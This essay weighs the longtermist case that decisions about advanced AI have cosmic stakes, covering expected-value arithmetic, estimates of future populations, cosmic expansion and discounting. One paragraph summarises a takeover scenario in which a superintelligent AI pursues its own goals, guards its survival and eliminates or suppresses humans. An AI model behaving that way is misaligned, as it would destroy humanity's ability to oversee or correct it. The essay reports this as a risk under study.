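# Weighing the Cosmic Stakes of Decisions about Advanced AI

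## The claim that decisions about AI have cosmic stakes

Some philosophers and AI researchers, and a few heads of AI companies, hold that decisions about advanced AI could settle the course of Earth-originating civilisation for millions of years and across many galaxies. They conclude that this possible effect should weigh heavily in those decisions, and some think it should outweigh everything else. The claim combines astronomy, forecasting and ethics. Its core goes back at least to a 2003 paper about settling space, in which AI hardly figured, but the people who make the claim today mostly have AI in mind.

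### The basic terms

"Cosmic" has a fairly precise meaning in this debate. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event on Earth today cannot affect the nearest star for about four years, or the far side of the Milky Way for tens of thousands. Physicists call everything in space and time that an event could affect its *future light cone*. The expansion of the universe sets a further limit, because sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe or signal to reach them. The *affectable universe* is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.

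*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition covers only effects, so a system could meet it without being conscious or better than people at everything. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way this could happen. Economic growth has always depended on human labour, including the work of inventing things. AI that could do this work would remove that limit, since anyone with enough hardware can copy software. If AI systems then took over AI research as well, each generation could speed up the arrival of the next. In this scenario, the transformation might take decades or less, whereas the agricultural and industrial revolutions took centuries or millennia.

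An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential, such as humanity surviving but never regaining control of its future. A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in how good the future is at each time, whether or not humanity survives. If one ideology took hold of every later society and made life somewhat worse for a million years, that would be a trajectory change, and it would also be an existential catastrophe if the loss were drastic and permanent. A small but lasting improvement in how later societies treat their members would be a trajectory change but not a catastrophe. People who talk only about extinction tend to overlook this last kind of case.

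*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Someone can hold this view and give equal priority to poverty or disease. *Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. It has an axiological form, about which options are best, and a deontic form, about what we ought to do. Someone might accept the first and reject the second, for example because they think duties to living people limit what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome.

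The standard statement is in *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). Their axiological thesis is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now.

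"Weighing the Cosmic Stakes of Decisions about Advanced AI" assesses options by what a person could know when deciding, not by how things turn out. For most of the paper, this means using *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 10 lives for certain.

Greaves and MacAskill use "most important decisions" in the thesis to mean a society or an individual deciding how to spend money, with no restriction on the cause, and an individual choosing a career. They argue that strong longtermism follows from these cases even if it fails for every other decision. So the thesis doesn't automatically cover a laboratory deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to license a data centre. Anyone applying it to such a decision has to show how much the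 decision changes the probability of some lasting outcome.

### From settling space to building AI

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) started from the observation that stars are burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to sustain worthwhile lives. Every year of delay in settling the reachable universe therefore prevents an enormous number of such lives. This seems to imply that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should favour developing technology as fast as possible.

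Bostrom rejected that lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically influence lasts for years or decades. A delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas a catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether loses all of it. Even a very small change in the probability of eventual success matters more than a change in its date, so Bostrom summarized the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!"

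Bostrom also argued that one need not be a utilitarian to reach this conclusion. A broader conception of a good life, one that includes relationships or noble character, leads to a similar conclusion as long as each life's value doesn't shrink because there are many others, and a good counts the same whenever it occurs. The argument does depend on the claim that creating additional good lives makes the world better. Bostrom recognized that utilitarians who care only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, would have to weigh speed against safety.

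AI has almost no role in Bostrom's argument. He mentions a technological "singularity" once, as something that might allow people already alive to see the settlement of space, and his largest population figures assume computer-simulated minds, but he wanted to reduce existential risk in general. Many authors now use his title phrase for the value lost if expansion into space fails or is flawed, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost if it is late, according to *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the EA Forum. The forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The page suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the newer sense, which matters most for AI.

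Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis broadened the argument somewhat. As Greaves and MacAskill summarise it, he held that "what matters most" is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. A trajectory can be better or worse in ways unrelated to extinction, so the question was no longer only whether civilisation would reach the stars.

Greaves and MacAskill then used the argument to compare ways to spend money. They looked for states of the world that would last for an extremely long time once reached, that differ greatly in value, and that people today could make more or less likely. Human extinction is the clearest example. Their other examples involve artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain.

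They describe two ways in which it could go wrong. In a takeover, a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals gathers resources, guards against threats to its survival, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humans. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian state develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army then make rebellion impossible, and the leader hands power to an AI successor built to share his ideology. Because software can copy itself indefinitely, the regime wouldn't end with anyone's death.

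In either story, the universe could still be inhabited. A ruling AI might settle other star systems for its own purposes and populate them with other AIs, whose lives could go well or badly. These cases are therefore as much trajectory changes as extinction risks, although Greaves and MacAskill don't use the term "trajectory change".

Their cost figures help to explain why AI came to dominate the discussion. Suppose that 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives lie ahead, which is their figure for a humanity that stays on Earth and lasts about a million years. By their estimates, $100 spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids then saves 0.00003 lives in expectation, and $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02. The same amount spent on reducing the risks of AI does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on antimalarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives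 in the near term. Of the three ways to reduce risk, only AI beats bednets, and it is also the one for which they say no hard quantitative evidence exists. They based that estimate on expert surveys and their own judgement. If the future is assumed to hold more lives, the asteroid and pandemic spending also beats bednets, so the case depends less on AI the larger the future one assumes.

80,000 Hours, which has warned of catastrophic risks from AI since 2016, now ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity. Space settlement is still part of the argument, but it now helps determine how much people could gain or lose from the decision they currently face about AI.

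### The claim in the words of company leaders

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said publicly that the company could "maybe" capture "the light cone of all future value" if it achieved its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that no single group of investors should own so much. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter written mainly by Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer against a planned restructuring of OpenAI, quotes the remark and dates it to 2020. Obsolete, a newsletter that reported on the letter, explains the light cone as all of the universe that life from Earth could theoretically affect. That is closer to the definition of the affectable universe than to the physicists' definition of a light cone, but it seems to be what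 Altman meant.

Altman qualified that sentence with "maybe", and he was talking about who should own the proceeds, a narrower question than what humanity should do. Still, the company's legal structure addressed a similar concern. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of investors and employees and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the business. The for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in it. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the new arrangement to October 2025. Altman may also have talked about more than ownership in private. The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that he had discussed colonising the light cone at OpenAI.

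Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, went further on 5 October 2026. He posted on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on, mainly to start the operating system. The biological bootloader is presumably humanity. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, a critical essay that reproduces the post, reports that many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took Musk to be saying that AI should replace our species. Musk didn't say so outright, and one could value the spread of superintelligence while wanting humans to flourish alongside it. But the reading is understandable, because a bootloader has little left to do once the main system is running.

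These remarks are evidence of how people with unusual influence over AI think, but not that the stakes are real, since neither man offered a probability or an argument. The remarks also leave open what a good outcome would be. Altman worried about a few investors owning the future, whereas Musk said it would be a success if superintelligence reached the stars, without saying what would happen to people. People who agree that the stakes are astronomical can still disagree about whether a given decision would make the outcome better or worse.

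### Putting numbers on the claim

A simple product makes the disagreements easier to locate:

**Expected long-run gain = (change in the probability of a lasting outcome) × (share of the future over which the difference persists) × (future lives at stake) × (moral weight per life)**

The change in probability is how much a decision raises the chance of the better outcome, and it is negative if the decision lowers that chance. The share of the future is 1 if the difference lasts as long as civilisation would have lasted, and close to 0 if later events soon erase it. The number of lives includes everyone who would live in that future, and could include digital minds. The moral weight is how much each of those lives counts compared with the life of someone alive today.

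A hypothetical example illustrates the product. A government is considering an AI safety programme that would cost $1 billion and lower the probability of human extinction through AI this century by 1 in 100,000. These numbers match the cautious estimate that Greaves and MacAskill give for AI spending. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted work would remove at least 1% of that risk. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Their estimate covers any AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, but the example covers only extinction so that it's clear what the programme would help prevent.

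About 8.3 billion people are alive today, a figure Torres also uses, so a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the chance that all of them die saves 83,000 lives in expectation. The programme will very probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. The 83,000 is an average over that outcome and the very unlikely one in which the programme saves everyone.

The government could instead buy insecticide-treated bednets. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that these save a life for about $4,000, and they treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near term. At that price, $1 billion would save 250,000 lives, three times as many as the safety programme. They assume that the price holds even for very large sums. If it rose as the neediest regions got enough nets, the gap would narrow. A government that considered only people now alive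 should buy the nets.

If there are 10^14 future lives, the difference persists for the whole of that future, and each life has the same weight as a present one, the long-run gain is 1/100,000 × 1 × 10^14 × 1, or one billion lives. The programme's gain is then 4,000 times that of the nets.

A future confined to Earth is enough to change the ranking. The programme matches the nets once about 25 billion lives are at stake, including the 8.3 billion people alive now. The other 17 billion or so would live within the next two centuries, if Earth supported 10 billion lives per century. With these inputs, someone who finds talk of the light cone absurd could still prefer the safety programme. Very large future populations become essential when the change in probability is much smaller. If the programme lowered the risk by only 1 in a trillion, 10^14 future lives would yield an expected gain of 100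 lives, and the future population would have to be thousands of times larger for the programme to match the nets.

The factors behind the 4,000 to 1 lead are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too, and two assumptions that aren't outlandish are enough to reverse it. If the difference persists over only a thousandth of the future, the gain falls to a million lives, still four times what the nets save. If each future life also counts for a tenth as much as a present one, the gain falls to 100,000, which is less than the nets save even after adding back the 83,000 expected lives of people alive today.

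The sign of the first factor is a bigger worry than its size. A programme meant to make AI safer might instead speed up its development, or give a careless developer false confidence. If it raised the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss by the same arithmetic would be a billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill also deliberately leave the nets' long-run effects out of the comparison. They accept that distributing bednets might turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

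## Estimating how large the future could be

In the product above, the number of future lives depends on how long civilisation lasts and how many people live in each century. The population in each century depends on how much space and energy civilisation can reach. Astronomers have measured some of these inputs quite precisely, but others are little better than guesses, so published totals range from about 10^14 to 10^58 lives.

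### How long civilisation could last

The lowest benchmark is based on humanity's own survival record. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for over 200,000 years, which would be surprising if those hazards were very dangerous. A statistical analysis of this record, cited by Greaves and MacAskill, implies that humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years before a natural extinction. Benchmarks based on other species are longer. Hominin species lasted around a million years on average, and estimates for mammal species run from half a million to 6 million. Mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years. Earth should stay habitable for humans for around a billion years, the Sun has over 5 billion years left in its present phase, and stars will keep forming for roughly 10 trillion years.

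Humans might outlast other mammals because they live on every continent and can track asteroids, but they might also die out sooner because they can engineer viruses. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Newberry (2021) cites estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 that range from 1% (the forecasting site Metaculus) to 19% (a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks). He still treats a million years as a conservative expected lifespan for humanity, because the figure could be too low by much more than it could be too high. At worst, human-made risks cut the million years to nothing, whereas a civilisation that controlled its risks might last hundreds of millions of years. A 50% chance of dying out almost immediately would halve the expected lifespan, but a 1% chance of lasting 100 million years would roughly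 double it.

This works only if the risk eventually falls and stays low. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, civilisation would last about 10,000 more years on average, a hundredth of Newberry's figure.

### The limit set by cosmic expansion

The affectable universe is the region that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach. It is limited because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region's radius is 16.5 billion light years, measured by the galaxies' current positions. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so more than 95% of its galaxies are already out of reach.

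The reachable region also shrinks over time. It loses about three galaxies a year, or one in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilisation that hadn't left could reach only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

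Bostrom claimed that little is lost by delay. On Ord's numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. This figure counts only the galaxies that delay would put out of reach, whereas Bostrom began with the starlight going to waste. Ord thinks the wasted light may hardly matter, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass. Dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7% of its mass as light, if anyone learned how to exploit this.

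Twenty billion galaxies is an upper bound. A craft averaging 10% of the speed of light gets a tenth as far, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. And 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which a civilisation may never be able to use.

Ord's limit assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. That assumption has become less secure. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes hints of change in the largest 3D map of the universe so far, made with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. The map alone fits the standard model, but hints that dark energy is weakening appear when researchers combine it with other measurements, according to IFAE's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy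 May Evolve*. Fermilab reports that a model with changing dark energy seems to fit the combined data well. The expansion is still accelerating, according to Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* (2026), which covers a separate survey with the tightest constraints yet on models of the expansion.

If dark energy weakened only a little, Ord's picture would stay roughly the same. If it weakened until the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, although most of their matter might have decayed before anyone arrived. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could tear apart galaxies and eventually atoms. The hints suggest that dark energy is weakening, so if they hold up, they are more likely to enlarge the estimate than to shrink it.

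### Whether anyone could get there

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most detailed case for settling other galaxies. They use what they call exploratory engineering, working out designs that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that any task can be automated. Nature already contains machines that copy themselves, such as the acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds an oak that makes more acorns.

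Armstrong and Sandberg's probe carries a replicator, a device that lands on an asteroid or planet and makes copies of itself from local material. An earlier design by the engineer Robert Freitas weighed 500 tonnes, and a theoretical molecular assembler would weigh less than a bacterium. They assume a replicator of 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms.

A launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to stop itself. The fuel this takes grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose:

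**starting mass ÷ final mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ u)**

Here v is the speed the rocket must lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of c. For a fission rocket, they estimate u at 0.0397. Braking from half the speed of light requires a starting mass about a million times the final mass, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of around 35 tonnes. A fusion rocket arriving at 80% of light speed would weigh 15 tonnes, and an antimatter rocket arriving at 99% would weigh only 5 kilograms.

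Dust could also destroy the probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. "Eternity in Six Hours" therefore assumes that 40 of the fastest probes are sent to each galaxy so that one can be expected to survive, or two of the slower ones.

The energy comes from the Sun, captured by collectors built from the planet Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, mine the planet, and launch the material into orbit as more solar collectors, which power more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and position, the growth is exponential, and the machines finish dismantling Mercury after about 31 years. The resulting swarm is assumed to turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

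The probes then fly directly to their targets, since a longer trip through empty space mostly just takes more time. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and at 99% they could reach about 4.1 billion. Launching all the fission probes would take half an hour of the swarm's energy output, while the fusion probes, the most energy-intensive case, would take the six hours in the paper's title. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

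The conclusion depends less on the replicator weighing 30 grams than one might expect. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take between roughly 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still brief on a cosmic scale, although each fission probe would weigh almost 600 million tonnes. The conclusion is more sensitive to the assumptions about the rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg say their claim to be conservative may be weakest on fission efficiency. According to the rocket formula, a quarter of the assumed efficiency would halve the exhaust speed and raise the starting mass from a million times the final mass to a trillion times. They leave out other ways of braking, such as magnetic sails, which might make up for lower efficiency.

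Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, or one that can keep working for millions of years in space. The paper makes a good case that physics doesn't forbid settlement, but it gives no probability of it happening. The cargo it describes is a small machine. A ship carrying human couples and life support would weigh thousands of tonnes, so biological people would probably have to be grown at the destination.

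### From energy to lives

Newberry estimates the future population from how far humanity spreads. For Earth, he multiplies the 11 billion people that the United Nations projected in 2019 for the end of this century by 10,000 centuries. For the Solar System, he scales the population up by about two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total energy output to the energy that reaches Earth, which gives around 2 × 10^19 people. He assumes they last 2.5 billion years, roughly halfway between a million years and the end of the Sun's present phase. For the Milky Way, he multiplies the Solar System population by the number of stars and assumes about 2.5 trillion years.

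The digital scenarios replace human bodies with conscious software. Newberry assumes that a digital mind needs about as much power as a human brain, some 20 watts, and that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running such minds. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
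| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

For the whole affectable universe, Newberry's own table gives 10^45 biological lives or 10^54 digital ones.

He calls the report a working draft that likely contains errors, and the Milky Way row seems to contain one. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people by at least 10^11 stars gives about 10^30 lives per century, but the table lists 10^25. By his own method, the biological total for the Milky Way should be around 10^41. This apparent error hardly matters here because the argument depends only on the number being very large.

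Guesses about how people would live affect the estimate even more. Newberry reports that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, estimated that at least 10^35 biological lives could exist given known physical limits, or 10^58 digital ones. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the biological figure assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. Newberry's estimate of 10^45 for the affectable universe is ten billion times the biological figure, mainly because he assumes far denser populations that last much longer.

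The physical quantities in these estimates are better known than the rest. Ord says that cosmologists have estimated the standard model's parameters to about 1%, and the Sun's output isn't in dispute. The number of galaxies is less certain, partly because there may be many faint ones that nobody has counted. But we can't measure how fast probes will travel, how long civilisation will last, or whether people will want to fill the space they reach.

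### Why the largest scenario dominates the average

Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will never leave Earth, and gives the remaining 0.01% to a biological civilisation that fills the Milky Way. Using the table's figures, the Earth scenario contributes about 10^14 expected lives. The Milky Way scenario contributes 0.01% of 10^36, or 10^32, which is a billion billion times as many. Almost all of the expected total comes from an outcome this person considers nearly impossible. Even if its probability were a trillion times smaller, the Milky Way scenario would still contribute a million times as many expected lives as the Earth scenario.

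Greaves and MacAskill infer that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They argue that nobody should be nearly certain that space settlement won't happen, since no known scientific obstacle rules it out. They ask the reader to compare the surprise of learning that civilisation had spread across many solar systems with the surprise of winning the lottery. This comparison is a fair challenge to someone who gives settlement one chance in a trillion. But in the table's scenarios, civilisation also has to fill the available space to capacity and keep it full for millions or trillions of years, which one could think much less likely than settlement itself.

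The figure of 10^24 is also less secure as a lower bound than they suggest. Newberry considers a sceptic who gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to filling the Solar System and no chance to anything larger, and who expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital people. He reports 10^28 expected lives for this case, but the inputs he lists give about 10^23, because the calculation is 10^27 divided by 10,000 and the digital share adds almost nothing. That is still a billion times more than the Earth scenario.

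Greaves and MacAskill recognise that the average may depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they also test their argument with 10^18 and 10^14 lives. With 10^14 lives, the $1 billion safety programme matches the bednets if it lowers extinction risk by only 1 in 400 million. With 10^24 lives, a reduction of 1 in 4 billion billion would be enough, if one is willing to base the decision on such small probabilities.

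### Digital minds, birth rates and our place in history

The evidence for digital consciousness is thinner than the table might suggest. Greaves and MacAskill point to leading theories in the philosophy of mind on which consciousness needn't be biological. Newberry relies mostly on surveys in which AI researchers expected machines to match humans at most or all tasks within decades. He accepts that such machines might not be people in the moral sense, but thinks the chance of digital people isn't negligible unless there is a compelling reason to call them impossible. That seems right, but rapid progress in AI makes capable machines more likely without showing that any of them would feel anything.

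If digital minds can't be conscious, half the table's rows no longer apply. The biological rows also become less likely, because software is much easier to send between stars than people are. So the doubts about settlement and about digital minds are not independent.

Falling birth rates could make even the Earth scenario's population estimate too high. Richer societies tend to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill note a conjecture that world population could level off around 2100 and then decline indefinitely, however many people the planet could feed. Newberry's figure assumes a steady population of 11 billion. If instead 10 billion people were born in the next century, and half as many in each later century as in the one before, there would be only 20 billion future births in total. Counting the 8.3 billion people alive today as well, the safety programme would save about 283,000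 lives in expectation, slightly more than the 250,000 that the nets save.

A decline that lasts forever is a strong assumption, since a single group that kept having larger families could eventually reverse it. But the conjecture also shows a weakness in the space scenarios, which rely on carrying capacity, the number of people who could live somewhere, even though people may not choose to have that many descendants.

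A more abstract objection, the Doomsday Argument, uses only our position in the order of births. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10^14 more are coming, we are among the first 0.1% of all humans, which looks like a coincidence. If we assume that we are equally likely to be anywhere in the order, there is a 90% chance that we aren't in the first tenth, in which case fewer than a trillion humans will ever live.

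Newberry replies that the starting assumption is contested. On a rival view, a person is more likely to exist if more people exist in total, and this cancels the effect exactly. He adds that the argument doesn't lower the expected number of people, because the probability it gives to enormous populations shrinks so slowly that the expected number is infinite. At most, the argument should make us think a short future is more likely than we otherwise would.

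### Whether others already hold the space

If humans could settle other galaxies, another civilisation could have done so first. Armstrong and Sandberg run their equations backwards and find that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. Yet we see no sign of visitors. This is a harder version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other intelligent life when it has had so much time and space to arise. If civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread, the estimates of how long ours will last are too high.

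A less worrying answer is that intelligent life is extremely rare. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord defend it in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Earlier calculations multiplied single best guesses for quantities such as how often life begins, and often predicted many civilisations. But some of these quantities are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. When the three researchers used ranges instead, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. It is then not very surprising that we see no other civilisations, and most of the space may be unoccupied.

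The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors argue that if advanced life requires several unlikely steps, it should become common only late in the universe's history. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a model of this kind in which humanity is among the first 1% of civilisations like ours that will ever exist. Hanson's group explains why we are so early by supposing that expansionist civilisations fill space and prevent later ones from arising, so any civilisation that arises must do so early. On this account, humanity would eventually meet others and would get only a share of the affectable universe.

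Our failure to see such neighbours is only weak evidence against them if they are far away and expanding fast. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only once it had covered half the distance to us. One expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we saw it.

If other civilizations took 99.9% of the affectable universe, 20 million galaxies would remain. That would cut Newberry's largest figures by a factor of 1,000, which is far less than the factor of ten billion between his estimate and Bostrom's. His Milky Way figures would change only if the other civilizations reached our galaxy.

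## Deciding how much future lives count

The example programme's gain of a billion lives depends on several moral assumptions. A life in a million years has to matter as much as one today, future lives have to be worth living, creating such lives has to be good, and creating twice as many has to be twice as good. Greaves and MacAskill make these assumptions mostly for convenience, and claim that their conclusion holds under most ways of relaxing them. The main exceptions they admit are views that give well-being less weight the later it comes, and "narrow" person-affecting views, which treat futures containing different people as incomparable.

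### Discounting for wealth, risk and time

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, but not all of their reasons apply to lives. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, organises the debate around the Ramsey equation:

**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption (roughly, goods and money), g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which well-being loses weight only because it comes later.

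Only δ affects how much a future life counts. The term ηg reflects that an extra $100 helps a rich person less than a poor one, which is no reason to think the rich person's life matters less. This term can make up much of a published discount rate. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus used rates of 1.4% and 5% and reached very different conclusions about climate policy, but δ accounted for only 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gap between their rates. The rest came from ηg.

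Extinction risk is another reason to discount, since there may be nobody left to enjoy a benefit in 2300. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year would shrink the expected future exactly as a δ of 0.1% does. But an estimate of that risk is a prediction about how many people will live, so it belongs in the number of expected lives, and also including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

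Pure time preference is much more drastic than it sounds. At 1% a year, one life today counts as much as 22,000 lives in 1,000 years. The Earth scenario has about 10^8 lives a year, so the discounted number of lives more than a century away is

**10^8 × exp(−100δ) ÷ δ**

At 1% a year this comes to 3.7 billion, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving them is worth about 37,000 lives. Adding the 83,000 expected lives of people alive today brings the programme's gain to 120,000, less than half of what the bednets save. Counting people born within the next century would add another 63,000, which is still not enough to match the bednets. At 0.1% a year, the lives more than a century away add about 900,000, and the programme's gain is roughly four times that of the bednets. If births in the next century are left out, the break-even rate is about 0.4%.

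Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest positive discount rate defeats their argument. This is true if humanity stays on Earth, but less clear if it expands quickly. Suppose people filled the Solar System to Newberry's capacity of 10^19 lives a century, starting 1,000 years from now. Even at 1% a year, the programme's gain would be about 4.5 billion lives. If the expansion came 5,000 years from now, it would add almost nothing. So discounting doesn't always favour the nets, but it makes nearly everything depend on the next couple of thousand years. It also undermines Bostrom's case for patience, because delaying the whole future by a year would reduce its value by 1%.

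### Whether later well-being matters less

Almost all moral philosophers favour a δ of zero. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of academic economists with expertise on the topic favoured zero. The basic argument for zero is impartiality. Curing a headache seems equally good in any year, if everything else about the patient is the same.

Greaves also argues from the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with no effect on anyone else. The later life is then better by the Pareto principle, but it can count as worse under a positive rate of pure time preference (δ).

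Discounting also has odd implications for the past. If the 1% rate applies in both directions, a death 500 years ago was about 150 times as bad as a death today. A discounter can avoid this by discounting only the future, but then the weights change as time passes. Someone might choose a small benefit in 2050 over a larger one in 2100, knowing that they would regret the choice in 2100. Greaves thinks such regret is arguably less bad than making a plan they know they will later try to reverse.

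On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking conditions, a δ of zero would require us to save over two thirds of our income for future people. Since those people will probably be richer than us, this looks even more excessive than asking the rich to give most of their money to the poor. Some economists reply that Arrow underestimated how quickly extra consumption loses value, or how much technical progress would enrich later generations. Others accept that we needn't make such sacrifices, but point out that this is a limit on what we owe and doesn't show that later well-being is worth less. I find the last reply convincing when it comes to ranking outcomes.

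If the future never ends and we don't discount it, its total value may have no upper limit or no definite sum, so that no plan counts as best. The Earth scenario avoids this problem only because it stops after a million years.

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* defends discounting by appeal to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. Parents have such a reason to favour their own child, and a generation might similarly have reason to favour people close to it in time. Mogensen suggests that philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have neglected these reasons. He also rejects Derek Parfit's objections that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms and that it would require δ to fall over time.

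The second of these matters a great deal for the arithmetic, even if it doesn't refute discounting. People may care more about their grandchildren than about strangers born in 300 years, but it's hard to see why they should feel closer to someone born in 5,000 years than to someone born in 10,000. If the weight of later lives levels off instead of shrinking forever, it must settle below about 1 in 6,000 for the nets to be the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill likewise doubt that partiality could justify enough discounting to defeat their argument.

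### Whether creating happy people is good

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, so adding happy lives is good. Extinction would be a disaster mainly because of the people who would never live. Many people find this strange. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *Person-affecting views* build on this intuition. On these views, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the absence of future generations isn't bad in itself.

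Parfit raised a well-known problem for each side. The total view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. Ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have ten times the total wellbeing of ten billion people with superb lives, at 100 units each, so on the total view the larger population is better. Some philosophers now think that nearly every credible theory implies some version of this conclusion. If so, it is a weaker reason to reject the total view.

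Parfit's non-identity problem challenges the view that a choice is worse only if it makes someone worse off. Who is born depends on exactly when people conceive, and almost any large policy changes that timing for many couples. Suppose a generation uses up its resources, so that people 200 years later have much poorer lives that are still worth living. If that generation had conserved its resources, different people would have been born. The depletion therefore made none of these later people worse off, yet most people think it was the worse choice.

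Another problem for neutrality arises when a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child leaves the world exactly as good as having none, whichever life the child has, then the two lives must be equally good, even though one is better. A defender of neutrality can say instead that a world with the child is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as one without. But then the programme's billion future lives have no definite value to weigh against the nets.

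Someone who ignores those lives should buy the nets, but only on the cautious risk estimate. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%, which includes catastrophes that people survive. If the risk of extinction through AI were 1%, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the programme would save 830,000 existing people, over three times as many as the nets would. Person-affecting views can support spending on AI safety. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence also takes the standpoint of existing people.

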